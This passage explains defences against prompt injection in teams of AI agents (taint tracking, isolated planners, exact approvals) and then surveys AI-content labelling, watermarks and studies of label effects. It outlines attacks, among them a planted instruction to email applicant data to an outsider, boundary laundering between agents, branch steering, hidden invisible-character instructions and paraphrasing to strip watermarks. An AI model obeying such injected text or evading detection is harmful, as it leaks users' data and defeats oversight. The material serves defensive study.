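CaMeL's tracking is a form of information-flow control, also known as taint tracking, in which software labels data at its source and works out a label for everything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system called FIDES that they built at Microsoft. In the simplest version, every value has the label T (trusted) or U (untrusted). If an output depends on n inputs with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, its label is:

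ℓ(output) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is T if both are T and U otherwise. FIDES joins the labels of everything the model read, because nobody can reliably work out which parts of a prompt influenced the answer. An output is therefore no more trusted than its least trusted input.

The table shows how the rule applies to the purchasing agent. The staff have told the agent to keep 200 seals in stock and to order the replacement if the supplier has withdrawn part A.

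| Value | What it depends on | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Target of 200 seals | Staff's instruction | T |
| Current stock of 60 | Warehouse system | T |
| Quantity to order, 140 | Target and current stock | T |
| Email naming part B as the replacement | Supplier | U |
| Part number "B" | Quarantined model's reading of the email | U |
| Mail agent's report recommending part B | Mail agent's instructions and the email | U |
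| Pressure rating of part B | Company's datasheets and the part number | U |
| Order for 140 of part B | Quantity and part number | U |

The pressure rating is genuine and comes from the company's own datasheets, but it is still untrusted under the rule because the supplier's email determined which part the agent looked up.

If the policy requires a trusted part number, the software blocks the order and the agent has to ask the purchasing manager. The company's engineers could instead keep a list of seals that fit the pump, and the policy could let a program mark a part number as trusted if it is on the list. In that case, a principal has decided in advance that this check is a good enough reason to believe the part number, a judgment that can't be made from the labels.

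The same rule stops the fraudster who emails a new bank account number. The number stays untrusted no matter how many of the company's agents repeat it, so a policy that accepts account numbers only from the supplier register blocks the payment.

Under this rule, everything an ordinary agent writes after reading one email is untrusted, so the software blocks every important action. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted values with variable names, as in Willison's design, while leaving trusted values visible. The planning model's context stays trusted until the model reads a variable's contents.

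When the next step depends on what an email says, FIDES can have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question or choose from a fixed list. A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, or one bit for yes or no. That is too little to hold an injected instruction, so a policy may let the planning model see the answer. The sender can still influence the answer, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious email could also make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

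### A team of isolated agents

Running CaMeL inside every agent doesn't make a team of agents secure. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a team of three agents to send Julie a Slack message summarising some job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent fetched the records and the orchestrator had them summarised, both following their original plans.

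The orchestrator then told the third agent, which sends notifications, to pass the summary to Julie, and included the summary in the same sentence. The third agent treated the whole sentence as its user's instruction, so its privileged model read the planted order and added a step to email the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction when it reaches the next. The Google case followed the same pattern, and the boundary there was a trusted account's comment.

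They also prove that the problem is general in teams where orchestrators call subagents as tools. If at least one tool returns untrusted data, and the agents can use a tool's result in their next request, then some user request will let untrusted data change the team's plan, even if every agent is secure on its own.

Multi-CaMeL splits each request to a subagent into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels when they move between agents. For example, a notification agent's privileged model receives only an instruction to send the provided content to the recipient. The content and the recipient's name arrive as variables it can't read.

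Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% without CaMeL) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%), raised the averages most. Without CaMeL, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, perhaps because the attacks came from a public benchmark from 2024.

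For current models, then, the case for multi-CaMeL rests mainly on its design. That design depends on accurate tracking, and the current interpreter misses some cases in which an untrusted value determines which part of the program runs. The design also covers only teams arranged as a tree, with each subagent answering to one orchestrator. Extending it to agents that write to each other freely or share a memory would need further work.

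### Fixed fields, separate identities and exact approvals

Developers can get some of this protection without a special interpreter. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends passing structured data between agents, such as required fields and fixed lists of options, because attackers can hide instructions in free text. The mail agent could send the payment agent a form containing a supplier's identifier, a part number, a quantity and a price. A program would check that the supplier is in the register and that the price is a plausible number. The form would have no field for an instruction such as "Approve the order today", unless someone had added one for comments. OpenAI cautions that such measures greatly reduce the risk but don't remove it.

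Each agent should also have its own account with only the permissions it needs, as Lisichkin recommended after the Google case. The mail agent's account could read mail and submit forms but not start a payment, and the payment agent's account could pay only registered suppliers. The company's software could then identify which agent made a request, and a fooled mail agent couldn't use another agent's permissions.

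Software can also remove an agent's permissions during a task. Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to show when this works. It compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the imaginary one. It meets this standard if software removes every tool an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores those tools. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection.

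Timing matters because if an agent reads an email and then a secret before it loses the ability to send messages, it could leak the secret in between. The proof covers leaks but not other harmful actions or teams of agents. Dongol also points out that an agent whose software blocked every tool call would count as secure.

If an agent must keep a dangerous tool, a person can approve its use, but the approval has to be specific. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply to an email, and the software lets the agent send one message. An injection makes the agent send her private data first, which uses up the approval, so the software blocks her real reply. If Alice approves the exact text instead, the software blocks any other message. Similarly, the purchasing manager should approve 140 of part B from a named supplier at a stated price, rather than "the seal order".

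*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to one exact tool call. The approval comes from outside the model and expires once the agent has used it, and nothing a model writes can create one. If the mail agent reports that the manager has approved an order, the software still waits for the real approval.

A person can still approve the wrong thing. Willison warned in 2023 that people who see too many requests learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. An approval screen that shows where each detail came from, such as "part number: supplier's email", would at least show the manager which detail to check.

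### Four defences tested on six agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured several of these defences on one team of agents. They built a system for analysing financial documents, with an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They then attacked it by 14 routes:

- three through the user's input, such as text imitating a system message
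- four through tools, including poisoned documents and altered tool descriptions
- four through messages between agents, such as planted instructions or text long enough to push the receiver's own instructions out of its context
- three through the orchestrator's coordination of the work, such as sending a task to the wrong agent or preventing a compromised job from ending

An attack counted as successful if it made an agent act outside its role. Paul and Nandy tried 50 attacks per route on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the highest of the three success rates. At first the agents' only guardrails were instructions in their system prompts, and four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one route.

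The table shows how often attacks succeeded with each defence added separately, and with all four together. For the single defences, the last column is the average of the other four columns, weighted by the number of routes in each.

| Defence | User input | Tools | Messages between agents | Orchestrator | All 14 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written guardrails only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
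| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Checks on text entering and leaving agents | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Tools restricted by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Monitoring for unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 4.2% |

Paul and Nandy report that signed messages reduced attacks through messages between agents by 91%, and that the text checks reduced attacks through tools by 78%. They also report that monitoring caught 84% of attacks on the orchestrator. Restricting tools stopped every observed attempt to gain extra permissions, but did little about attacks that used permissions an agent already had. The text checks lowered the overall attack rate most.

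The paper's final figure of 4.2% doesn't quite match its other results. The weighting that gives 31.2% for the guardrails gives 3.2% for all four defences, though the reduction is large whether the final figure is 3.2% or 4.2%.

The result for signed messages is harder to explain. A digital signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true or free of injected instructions. Signing supposedly blocks attacks in which a compromised agent puts malicious instructions in its own output, but that agent would still sign the output, and the signature would be valid. Paul and Nandy also attached a record of every agent that had contributed to a message, which may have helped. Alternatively, their test may have relied on forged messages that no real agent had signed. Signing made no difference to attacks through tools. If the mail agent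 believed the fraudster's email, its report of the new bank account would still carry a valid signature.

Paul and Nandy tested one system, which they built themselves, and attacked it with a fixed set of texts. They had refined some of these to get past the written guardrails, but an attacker who could adapt to the four defences would probably do better. They didn't measure how many tasks the protected system completed. The defences added about 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job with 15 messages between agents. The program that checks text for instructions flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. If these errors were independent, about 29% of 15-message jobs would have at least one false alarm.

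### How much useful work is lost?

Costa and colleagues measured security and task completion with AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
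| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without label checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent. With label checks, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, once Costa and colleagues had excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policy allowed. Average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% to 42% for the ordinary agent and to 50% for FIDES. Many of the blocked banking tasks involved a file that the user wanted the agent to read and act on, such as a bill, so the checks stopped legitimate tasks even though they were working as intended.

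More capable models lose less performance under isolation. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over an ordinary agent with the same checks grew from 8 to 16 points.

*SPA* (2026) describes another system that plans first and then tracks labels. Without label checks, four of 949 attacks (0.4%) succeeded. The checks stopped all four but reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly by rejecting plans that used untrusted data in a protected tool call. Few companies would turn the checks on given those figures, although a persistent attacker would probably succeed more than 0.4% of the time without them.

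With current models the loss is smaller but still noticeable. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

Most of the failures happened because the privileged model had to finish its plan before seeing any data, and the task turned out to need another step. In some cases a subagent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for something similar. The orchestrator's plan was already fixed, so it carried on with the wrong data. Isolation can therefore make accidental errors harder to catch, because preventing a subagent's report from hijacking the orchestrator also prevents the orchestrator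 from seeing any warning in the report.

Restrictive labels also spread between agents. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents without language models. In their simulation, an agent that handles labelled data keeps the label for the rest of the task, and so does any agent that receives data from it. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that ran under the label or introduced it.

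Teams that sent everything through one orchestrator did worst of the common layouts, because the orchestrator picked up every label it relayed. When four of the 20 tool calls in a task introduced a label, this layout lost about five percentage points more than one where agents passed data directly to whoever needed it. Letting more agents talk directly reduced the spread of labels but created more connections to monitor. Giving all the tools that introduce labels to a few agents also helped. No arrangement prevented the loss, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems need safe ways to remove labels.

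Much of the latest work is about what an agent can do after a refusal. When APPA blocks a tool call, it looks for a permitted way for the agent to continue. The agent might get approval for that exact call, complete a missing earlier step, or have a registered program clean the data. It can also have a temporary copy of itself read the untrusted text and return only a value from a fixed list, which keeps the original agent's context trusted. Kravchenko and colleagues report that agents with APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs.

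Another approach is to check every path through a plan before running any tool. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to do this. In one example, a security agent may disconnect a computer from the network only with another team's approval. Without an early check, the agent could spend a long time analysing an alert before discovering that its plan never asked for that approval. CaMeLoT shows the privileged model the path that breaks the rule, so the model can add the missing step.

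### When a false value fits the plan

An attacker who can't add a step to a plan may still be able to choose between the steps already in it. Suppose the purchasing agent's plan is to order part B if the supplier has withdrawn part A, and otherwise to order part A. A supplier who falsely reports withdrawing part A gets an order for part B, even though the agent follows its plan exactly. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They used tricks such as fake buttons to demonstrate it on agents that operate a computer through its screen.

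One response is to limit in advance what each branch may do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system that does this. The system blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks on four public benchmarks. For the purchasing agent, the branch for part B could allow only a small trial order.

False values are also a problem when the plan has no branches. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 90 tasks in which an attacker tries to corrupt a step that the task needs anyway. In one, an agent must use a shop's order record to set the refund in a dispute over damaged goods. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites an invented policy that would raise the refund to $1,074.99. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time. A defence that checks each tool call against a policy for the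 task reduced this only to 15.4%, because the agent was using a tool the task required, but with the wrong amount.

In each of these tasks, the user has specified which source to use, so a careful agent can reject the buyer's figure. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, the buyer would be the proper source, and a lie would be ordinary misinformation that only independent evidence could expose. The same is true of the supplier's claim that part A has been withdrawn. Labels can show that the claim came from the supplier, but Zhang, Bertran and colleagues note that neither CaMeL nor FIDES establishes whether such content is true. APPA has the same limit because a temporary copy that has been misled can return a false value from the permitted list.

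Narrow fields also lose information that an honest agent would otherwise pass on. A subagent that has studied part B might write three pages explaining that the seal fits but fails in hot oil. A form with only a yes/no field for fit would reduce that report to "yes". The form could include a field for temperature, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand. For open-ended research, it may be better to let an agent that can't place orders read the full report and discuss it with an engineer, who then decides what to buy.

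Limits on an agent's permissions still help when false information misleads the agent. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so a separate system caps how much any customer can receive. OpenAI applies the same idea in ChatGPT. If the model tries to send information from a conversation to a third party, software may either block the transfer or show the user the information and ask for confirmation.

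The pump manufacturer could let its agent order up to ten seals a month from registered suppliers without asking anyone. If the supplier lied about part B, the company would lose the price of ten seals and discover the lie when they leaked. The cap should apply to each month rather than each order, because otherwise a dishonest supplier could sell the agent ten seals every day.

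## How is machine-generated content labelled, and what does the label tell a reader?

The trust labels in a system like FIDES exist only inside one company's software. Text from outside may carry a provenance marker from its producer, such as an "AI-generated" notice at the top of a page or a signed record inside a file.

Suppose the supplier's agent writes a one-page comparison of parts A and B and sends it to the pump manufacturer. A label on that page could record four things: that a machine wrote it, which system wrote it, which sources the system used, and how reliable the comparison is.

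Knowing only that a machine wrote the page helps the purchasing agent least, since people misread datasheets too. The name of the system is more useful, because the agent may have seen that system's work before and could tell whether two reports came from the same model. With a list of sources, the agent could open the datasheets itself or notice that two reports rely on the same email. A statement about reliability, for example that an engineer had checked the pressure ratings, would help most in deciding whether to order the part, but the agent would need to check that statement too if it came from the supplier.

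Most labels record only that a machine made the content. Some also name the system, and very few go further.

### Notices and signed records

The simplest label is a visible notice. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* includes an optional EU icon for this purpose, in three variants. Anyone can remove a notice by copying the text without it, or add one to a page that a person wrote.

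Signed records are harder to forge than unsigned ones. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for them called Content Credentials. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, each credential has three parts. Assertions are statements about the file, such as that a program created it. The claim is a record that refers to those assertions, and the claim signature is a digital signature on that record.

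If the supplier's agent exported its comparison as a PDF, its software would first calculate a hash of the file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. The software would store the hash as one assertion and record in another that an AI system created the document. It would then list the assertions in the claim, each with its own hash, sign the claim with the supplier's private key, and embed the result in the file.

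To verify the credential, the reader's software checks the signature and whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. It then checks each assertion against the claim, recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the stored one. If someone had changed "fits" to "does not fit", the two hashes would differ. A trusted timestamp lets the credential remain valid after the signer's certificate expires.

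None of this shows that part B fits the pump. *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) stresses that a valid credential is not a judgement that the provenance data is true. Signed messages between agents have the same limit.

The format also lets an assertion list a file's sources, called "ingredients", which may be an earlier version of the file, other files it contains, or inputs such as a model's prompt. Signers can also define their own assertions. The supplier could therefore list both datasheets and add that an engineer had checked the ratings. But all of this is optional, and the reader's software could confirm only that the supplier had signed the statement.

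Social media platforms often resize or recompress uploads, and C2PA acknowledges that they routinely remove or corrupt credentials in the process. Its remedy is to keep a copy of the credentials in an online repository. Software can find the copy through an invisible watermark in the content, or through a fingerprint, a code that stays roughly the same after small changes to the content. Fingerprint matches are approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person review them.

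### Signing plain text

Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a software library, implements the three methods in version 2.4 of the C2PA standard. It puts the credential in the HTML header of a web page or in a comment in source code. Plain text has no separate place to store the credential, so the library converts each byte of it into one of 256 invisible characters and adds them all to the end of the text.

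Encypher says these characters survive copy and paste, which is true when someone copies the whole text. Copying only the opening paragraph leaves the credential behind, and changing a word after copying invalidates it. Printing or retyping the text removes it.

Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, point out that the method also breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that defines the characters computers use, because it uses some of them for something other than their specified purpose. Unicode's technical committee had already been unenthusiastic about a proposal for two new control characters that would mark text with AI-related declarations, because it considered such information to be markup, which belongs in a structured format. After discussing the fragility and security of C2PA's method, the committee recommended setting up a formal liaison with C2PA.

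Attackers use invisible characters to hide instructions that an agent's model can read and a person can't, so a careful developer may strip them from all incoming text. This also removes any credential encoded in those characters, so the software has to check the credential first.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A statistical watermark adds nothing to the text, because the mark is in the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known method in 2023, and researchers still use it as a baseline under the name KGW. Before the model chooses each word, a program uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then makes the green words somewhat more likely. (Models actually choose tokens, which can be parts of words.)

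Suppose the supplier's agent has written "part B is", and the model gives "suitable" a probability of 50%, "compatible" 30% and "fine" 20%. The key and the word "is" put "compatible" on the green list and the other two on the red list. If the program triples the weight of green words, the weights become 50, 90 and 20. Dividing each by their total, 160, gives new probabilities of 31%, 56% and 13%. "Compatible" is now the most likely choice, and the sentence still reads normally.

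A detector with the key reconstructs the list for each position and counts the green words. If the text has T words, G of them are green, and a share γ of the vocabulary is green each time, the score is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With half of the vocabulary green, someone who doesn't know the key will use about 100 green words in a 200-word text. If the detector finds 140, the score is 40 / 7.1, or about 5.7. Unmarked text would score that high less than once in 100 million tries. A 20-word message with the same proportion, 14 out of 20, scores only 1.8. About 6% of unmarked messages would score at least that high, so a watermark is of little use on a subagent's one-line report.

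Exact copying and changes of format don't alter the words, so a watermark can survive a move from a PDF to an email, even though the move would destroy signed metadata. Paraphrasing does much more damage, because replacing a word can change its colour and changes the list of green words for the next position. Suppose a paraphraser keeps only 40% of the pairs of neighbouring words in the 200-word text. The expected number of green words falls to 0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × 100 = 116, just below the 117 required by a detector that may wrongly flag at most 1% of unmarked texts.

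Some versions make each list depend on several previous words. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this improves the prose but makes the watermark more fragile, because replacing any of those words can destroy the signal. Translating a text into another language and back weakens detection for the same reason.

*DMark* (2025) tested how well watermarks survive paraphrasing. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector found the KGW watermark in 17.0% of texts paraphrased by a GPT model and 29.6% of those rewritten with DIPPER, a paraphrasing program. The paper's best new method raised these rates to 51.2% and 72.6%. The tests used diffusion language models, which can fill in words out of order, so the previous word may be missing when KGW needs it. KGW would probably do better on models that generate words in order.

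A weak detector also produces misleading flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are paraphrased machine text with a KGW watermark, and the detector performs as it did on the GPT paraphrases. It will flag 17 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900, so about a third of its flags will be wrong.

*OpenMarkX* (2025) describes a watermark for the outputs of open-source models and agents. It measures detection by the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. After rewriting with DIPPER at two settings, the new watermark scored 0.90 and 0.87, and the strongest earlier method scored 0.86 and 0.84. In a harder test, an attacker who had the detector or the secret key produced eight rewrites of each text and kept the one with the lowest score. The new watermark was then detectable in 3% of texts, and the KGW watermark in none.

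An ordinary watermark shows only that the text probably came from a system using a particular key. *Look It Up* (2026) describes one that can also hide a short message, which could identify the system. When an attacker could change 10% of the tokens, the message survived deleted words and light paraphrase reasonably well, but inserted words caused more errors. The paper excludes heavy paraphrase by another model, on the grounds that an attacker with such a model could often use it to write new text with no watermark. A better watermark would not prevent this, however reliably it could be detected.

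### What readers are meant to do with a label

Labels are meant to help people judge AI output better. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that people who know they are dealing with an AI system can adjust their trust and avoid relying on it too much. Experiments can test whether they actually do.

A crawler that collects training data could also use labels to filter out machine-written pages, so that a new model doesn't learn older models' mistakes. A research agent could count a claim repeated on five pages by one model as little more than one piece of evidence. A company's mail system could route labelled offers to a quarantined model, or to a person when a large order depends on them.

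An "AI-generated" notice is enough for the crawler, but the research agent needs a label that identifies the system that wrote each page, and preferably the sources it used. Five pages with the same notice could come from five independent systems or from one system run five times.

The label also has to reach the agent. A model can't detect a watermark by reading the text, because it doesn't have the key. A program that extracts the readable text from a web page usually discards the HTML header and any credential in it. So the developer has to run the detector or check the signature first, then pass the result to the model in a field that outsiders can't write to. Otherwise an attacker could type "verified human author" into the text.

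Existing standards were written for people. C2PA describes its assertions as signals that a human can use to judge a file, and the European Commission wants detectors to give results that people can read. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers labelling, doesn't require the recipient of a text, whether a person or an agent, to look for a mark.

Coding agents already leave markers on their work. Claude Code, for instance, has by default added a line to its commits (saved sets of code changes) naming Claude as a co-author. An automated reviewer could check commits with that line more closely. But the line is ordinary text, so a programmer can delete it or add it to code that Claude didn't write.

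None of these markers affects authority, since neither the supplier's salesperson nor the supplier's agent is one of the purchasing agent's principals.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides labelling duties between providers and deployers. Providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, must put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, audio and video, and must provide a means of detection. Deployers, which use AI systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to label such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

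These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, and that extension has now expired. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies.

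The Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude much of what agents write. Providers do not have to mark messages between agents that no person sees, an agent's intermediate reasoning, or source code, including comments within it. Translations are also exempt, but summaries are not. An offer from the supplier's agent needs no mark if only the purchasing agent will process it, but it does need one if it is meant for the purchasing manager's inbox.

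Another part of Article 50 is more relevant to whose instructions count. It requires providers to design any system that deals directly with people to reveal that it is AI. The European Commission adds that an agent must also disclose the person it is acting for. The agent should identify itself again to its own user at key steps, including when it relies on another AI system's output. The purchasing manager would therefore learn that a message came from the supplier's agent, but a call between the two agents that nobody sees is again exempt.

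The code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that the code's two main techniques for marking content are signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks, and that fingerprints or logs are optional additions. A provider that logs its system's outputs can later check whether a text matches one of them. IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets the criteria for signed metadata, though the code does not name it.

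According to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained*, techniques are combined because no single one is currently effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as Article 50 requires. Text is especially difficult to label. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a draft of the code that gave text as the example of content for which metadata and watermarks might both be unreliable, and that allowed providers to use fingerprints or logs instead.

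The Commission would ideally like detectors that anyone can run on their own device. Readers could then check a text without asking the company that generated it, but an attacker could also keep rewriting a text and rerunning the detector until it no longer flagged the text, much as in the hardest OpenMarkX test.

China requires visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to include hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment delayed the Act's start date from January to August 2026.

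| Law | Start date | Machine-readable mark | Covers text | What the mark must identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 (2 December for marks from older systems) | Required | Yes | That AI generated or altered the content |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Required | Yes | AI origin, the provider and a content number |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Required | No | The provider, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier |

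None of the three requires a list of sources or an estimate of reliability. The Commission says providers don't have to keep a full history of where content came from.

### When the label is missing

If only some producers label their machine-generated text, readers may wrongly assume that a person wrote any text without a label. Suppose the pump manufacturer receives 100 messages about parts, 40 written by people and 60 by machines. Careful suppliers label 48 of the machine-written messages, and careless or dishonest ones leave the other 12 unlabelled. The purchasing agent then sees 52 unlabelled messages, 40 of them written by people. Any one of these probably came from a person, but if the agent assumed that all of them did, it would be wrong about nearly a quarter.

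The label can be even more misleading about reliability. Suppose serious errors appear in 5% of the labelled messages, 10% of those written by people and 50% of the unlabelled machine-written ones. Errors would then appear in 4 of the 40 messages written by people and 6 of the 12 unlabelled machine-written ones, or 19% of all unlabelled messages. An agent that trusts unlabelled text more because a person probably wrote it would favour a group with almost four times the error rate of the labelled one. It would also penalise the suppliers who label honestly, whose messages are the most accurate.

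These numbers are invented, and the result holds only if careless producers are less likely to label their messages. If labelling were unrelated to accuracy, a missing label would only make readers overestimate the chance that a human wrote the message. But someone who wants to deceive a buyer has a reason to remove the label, and paraphrasing is an easy way to do it.

Text can also legally lack a label because an editor reviewed it or because it dates from before August 2026. Article 50 doesn't explicitly cover bare models, as opposed to finished systems, so someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately may get text with no mark.

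Finding no watermark is also weak evidence that a person wrote a message. In the earlier example with 1,000 messages, 974 would pass the detector, and 83 of those would be machine-written. A message that passed would have an 8.5% chance of being machine-written, down from 10%.

China's measures require online platforms to check for the hidden label and to warn readers when content is "suspected" to be AI-generated, even if nobody has declared it. When there is no label, the platform has to recognise machine-written text itself, so it will miss some and wrongly flag some human writing.

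Another option is for the sources that readers rely on to sign their work, whether a person or a machine wrote it. If the seal manufacturer signed its datasheets, the purchasing agent could require a valid signature before using a pressure rating, and removing the signature would make a forged datasheet less useful to the forger. For everything else, the agent could record the origin as "unknown" and check an unlabelled message that "part B fits" against the datasheet, just as it would a labelled one.

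## Does an "AI-generated" label change what people believe?

The European Commission expects people to adjust their trust in something when they know that a machine wrote it. Researchers have tested this by showing people identical messages, headlines or pictures with different labels. In most of these experiments, an "AI-generated" label made people rate the content as slightly less accurate. Fewer experiments measured whether the label changed people's opinions about the subject, and most of those found little or no effect.

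### A test of persuasion

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether a label makes a political argument less persuasive. In July 2024 they surveyed 1,601 Americans, each about one of four claims, such as that colleges should pay their athletes salaries or that geoengineering is too risky to consider. They chose topics on which few people have firm views, so that a message could plausibly change minds. Participants rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message of about 100 words arguing for it.

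GPT-4o wrote every message, using two pieces of evidence and an expert quotation, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told one group that an "expert AI model" trained in US policy had generated the message, told another that a human policy expert had written it, and told the third nothing about the author.

| Stated author | Rise in agreement | Rated accuracy | Willingness to share |
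|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

In the version that Gallegos and colleagues published in 2026, 94.6% of the AI group and 89.3% of the human-expert group believed the label (92.0% combined). The abstract of the 2025 version gave 94.6% for both. The check on belief was lenient because it also passed people who said they hadn't wondered about the author until they were asked. In the group with no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

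Gallegos and colleagues planned the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels. Three points is almost a third of the messages' effect, so the study could easily have missed a smaller difference. After adjustment for people's starting views, the 95% interval for the AI label's effect compared with no label was −1.73 to +1.96 points, so at worst the label probably removed less than a fifth of the persuasion. Compared with the human label, the interval was −2.89 to +0.80, so the loss could have been about a quarter. When the researchers left out people who had failed the check, the estimated gap between the AI and human labels grew from 1.04 to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance.

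Comparing the AI label with no label matters more for policy, because text written by people would normally carry no label. Among older participants, the AI label made messages 3.13 points less persuasive than the human label did.

The study's design may have helped the AI messages. The label described the model as an expert, and the messages relied on cited facts, which readers may find convincing regardless of who presents them. A plain "AI-generated" label on an appeal to personal experience could weaken its persuasive effect more.

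### Experiments in which labels lowered belief

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed people a mixture of true and false headlines, some by journalists and some by ChatGPT. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each participant one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) used an article about universal basic income, formatted like a BBC web page. For half of the readers, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers came from a random sample of British adults, while participants in the other two studies had signed up to online survey panels.

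The table compares the effect of an AI label with no label at all.

| Study | Participants | Belief or rated accuracy | Another outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | 1,976 in the US | −0.21 on a six-point scale | Willingness to share: −0.12, not significant |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | 3,003 in the US and UK | −0.12 on a six-point scale | Willingness to share: −0.10, not significant |
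| Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | 3,223 in the US | −0.14 standard deviations | Willingness to share: −0.04 standard deviations, not significant |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 in Britain | −0.16 on a five-point scale | Support for the policy: −0.02 on a five-point scale, not significant |
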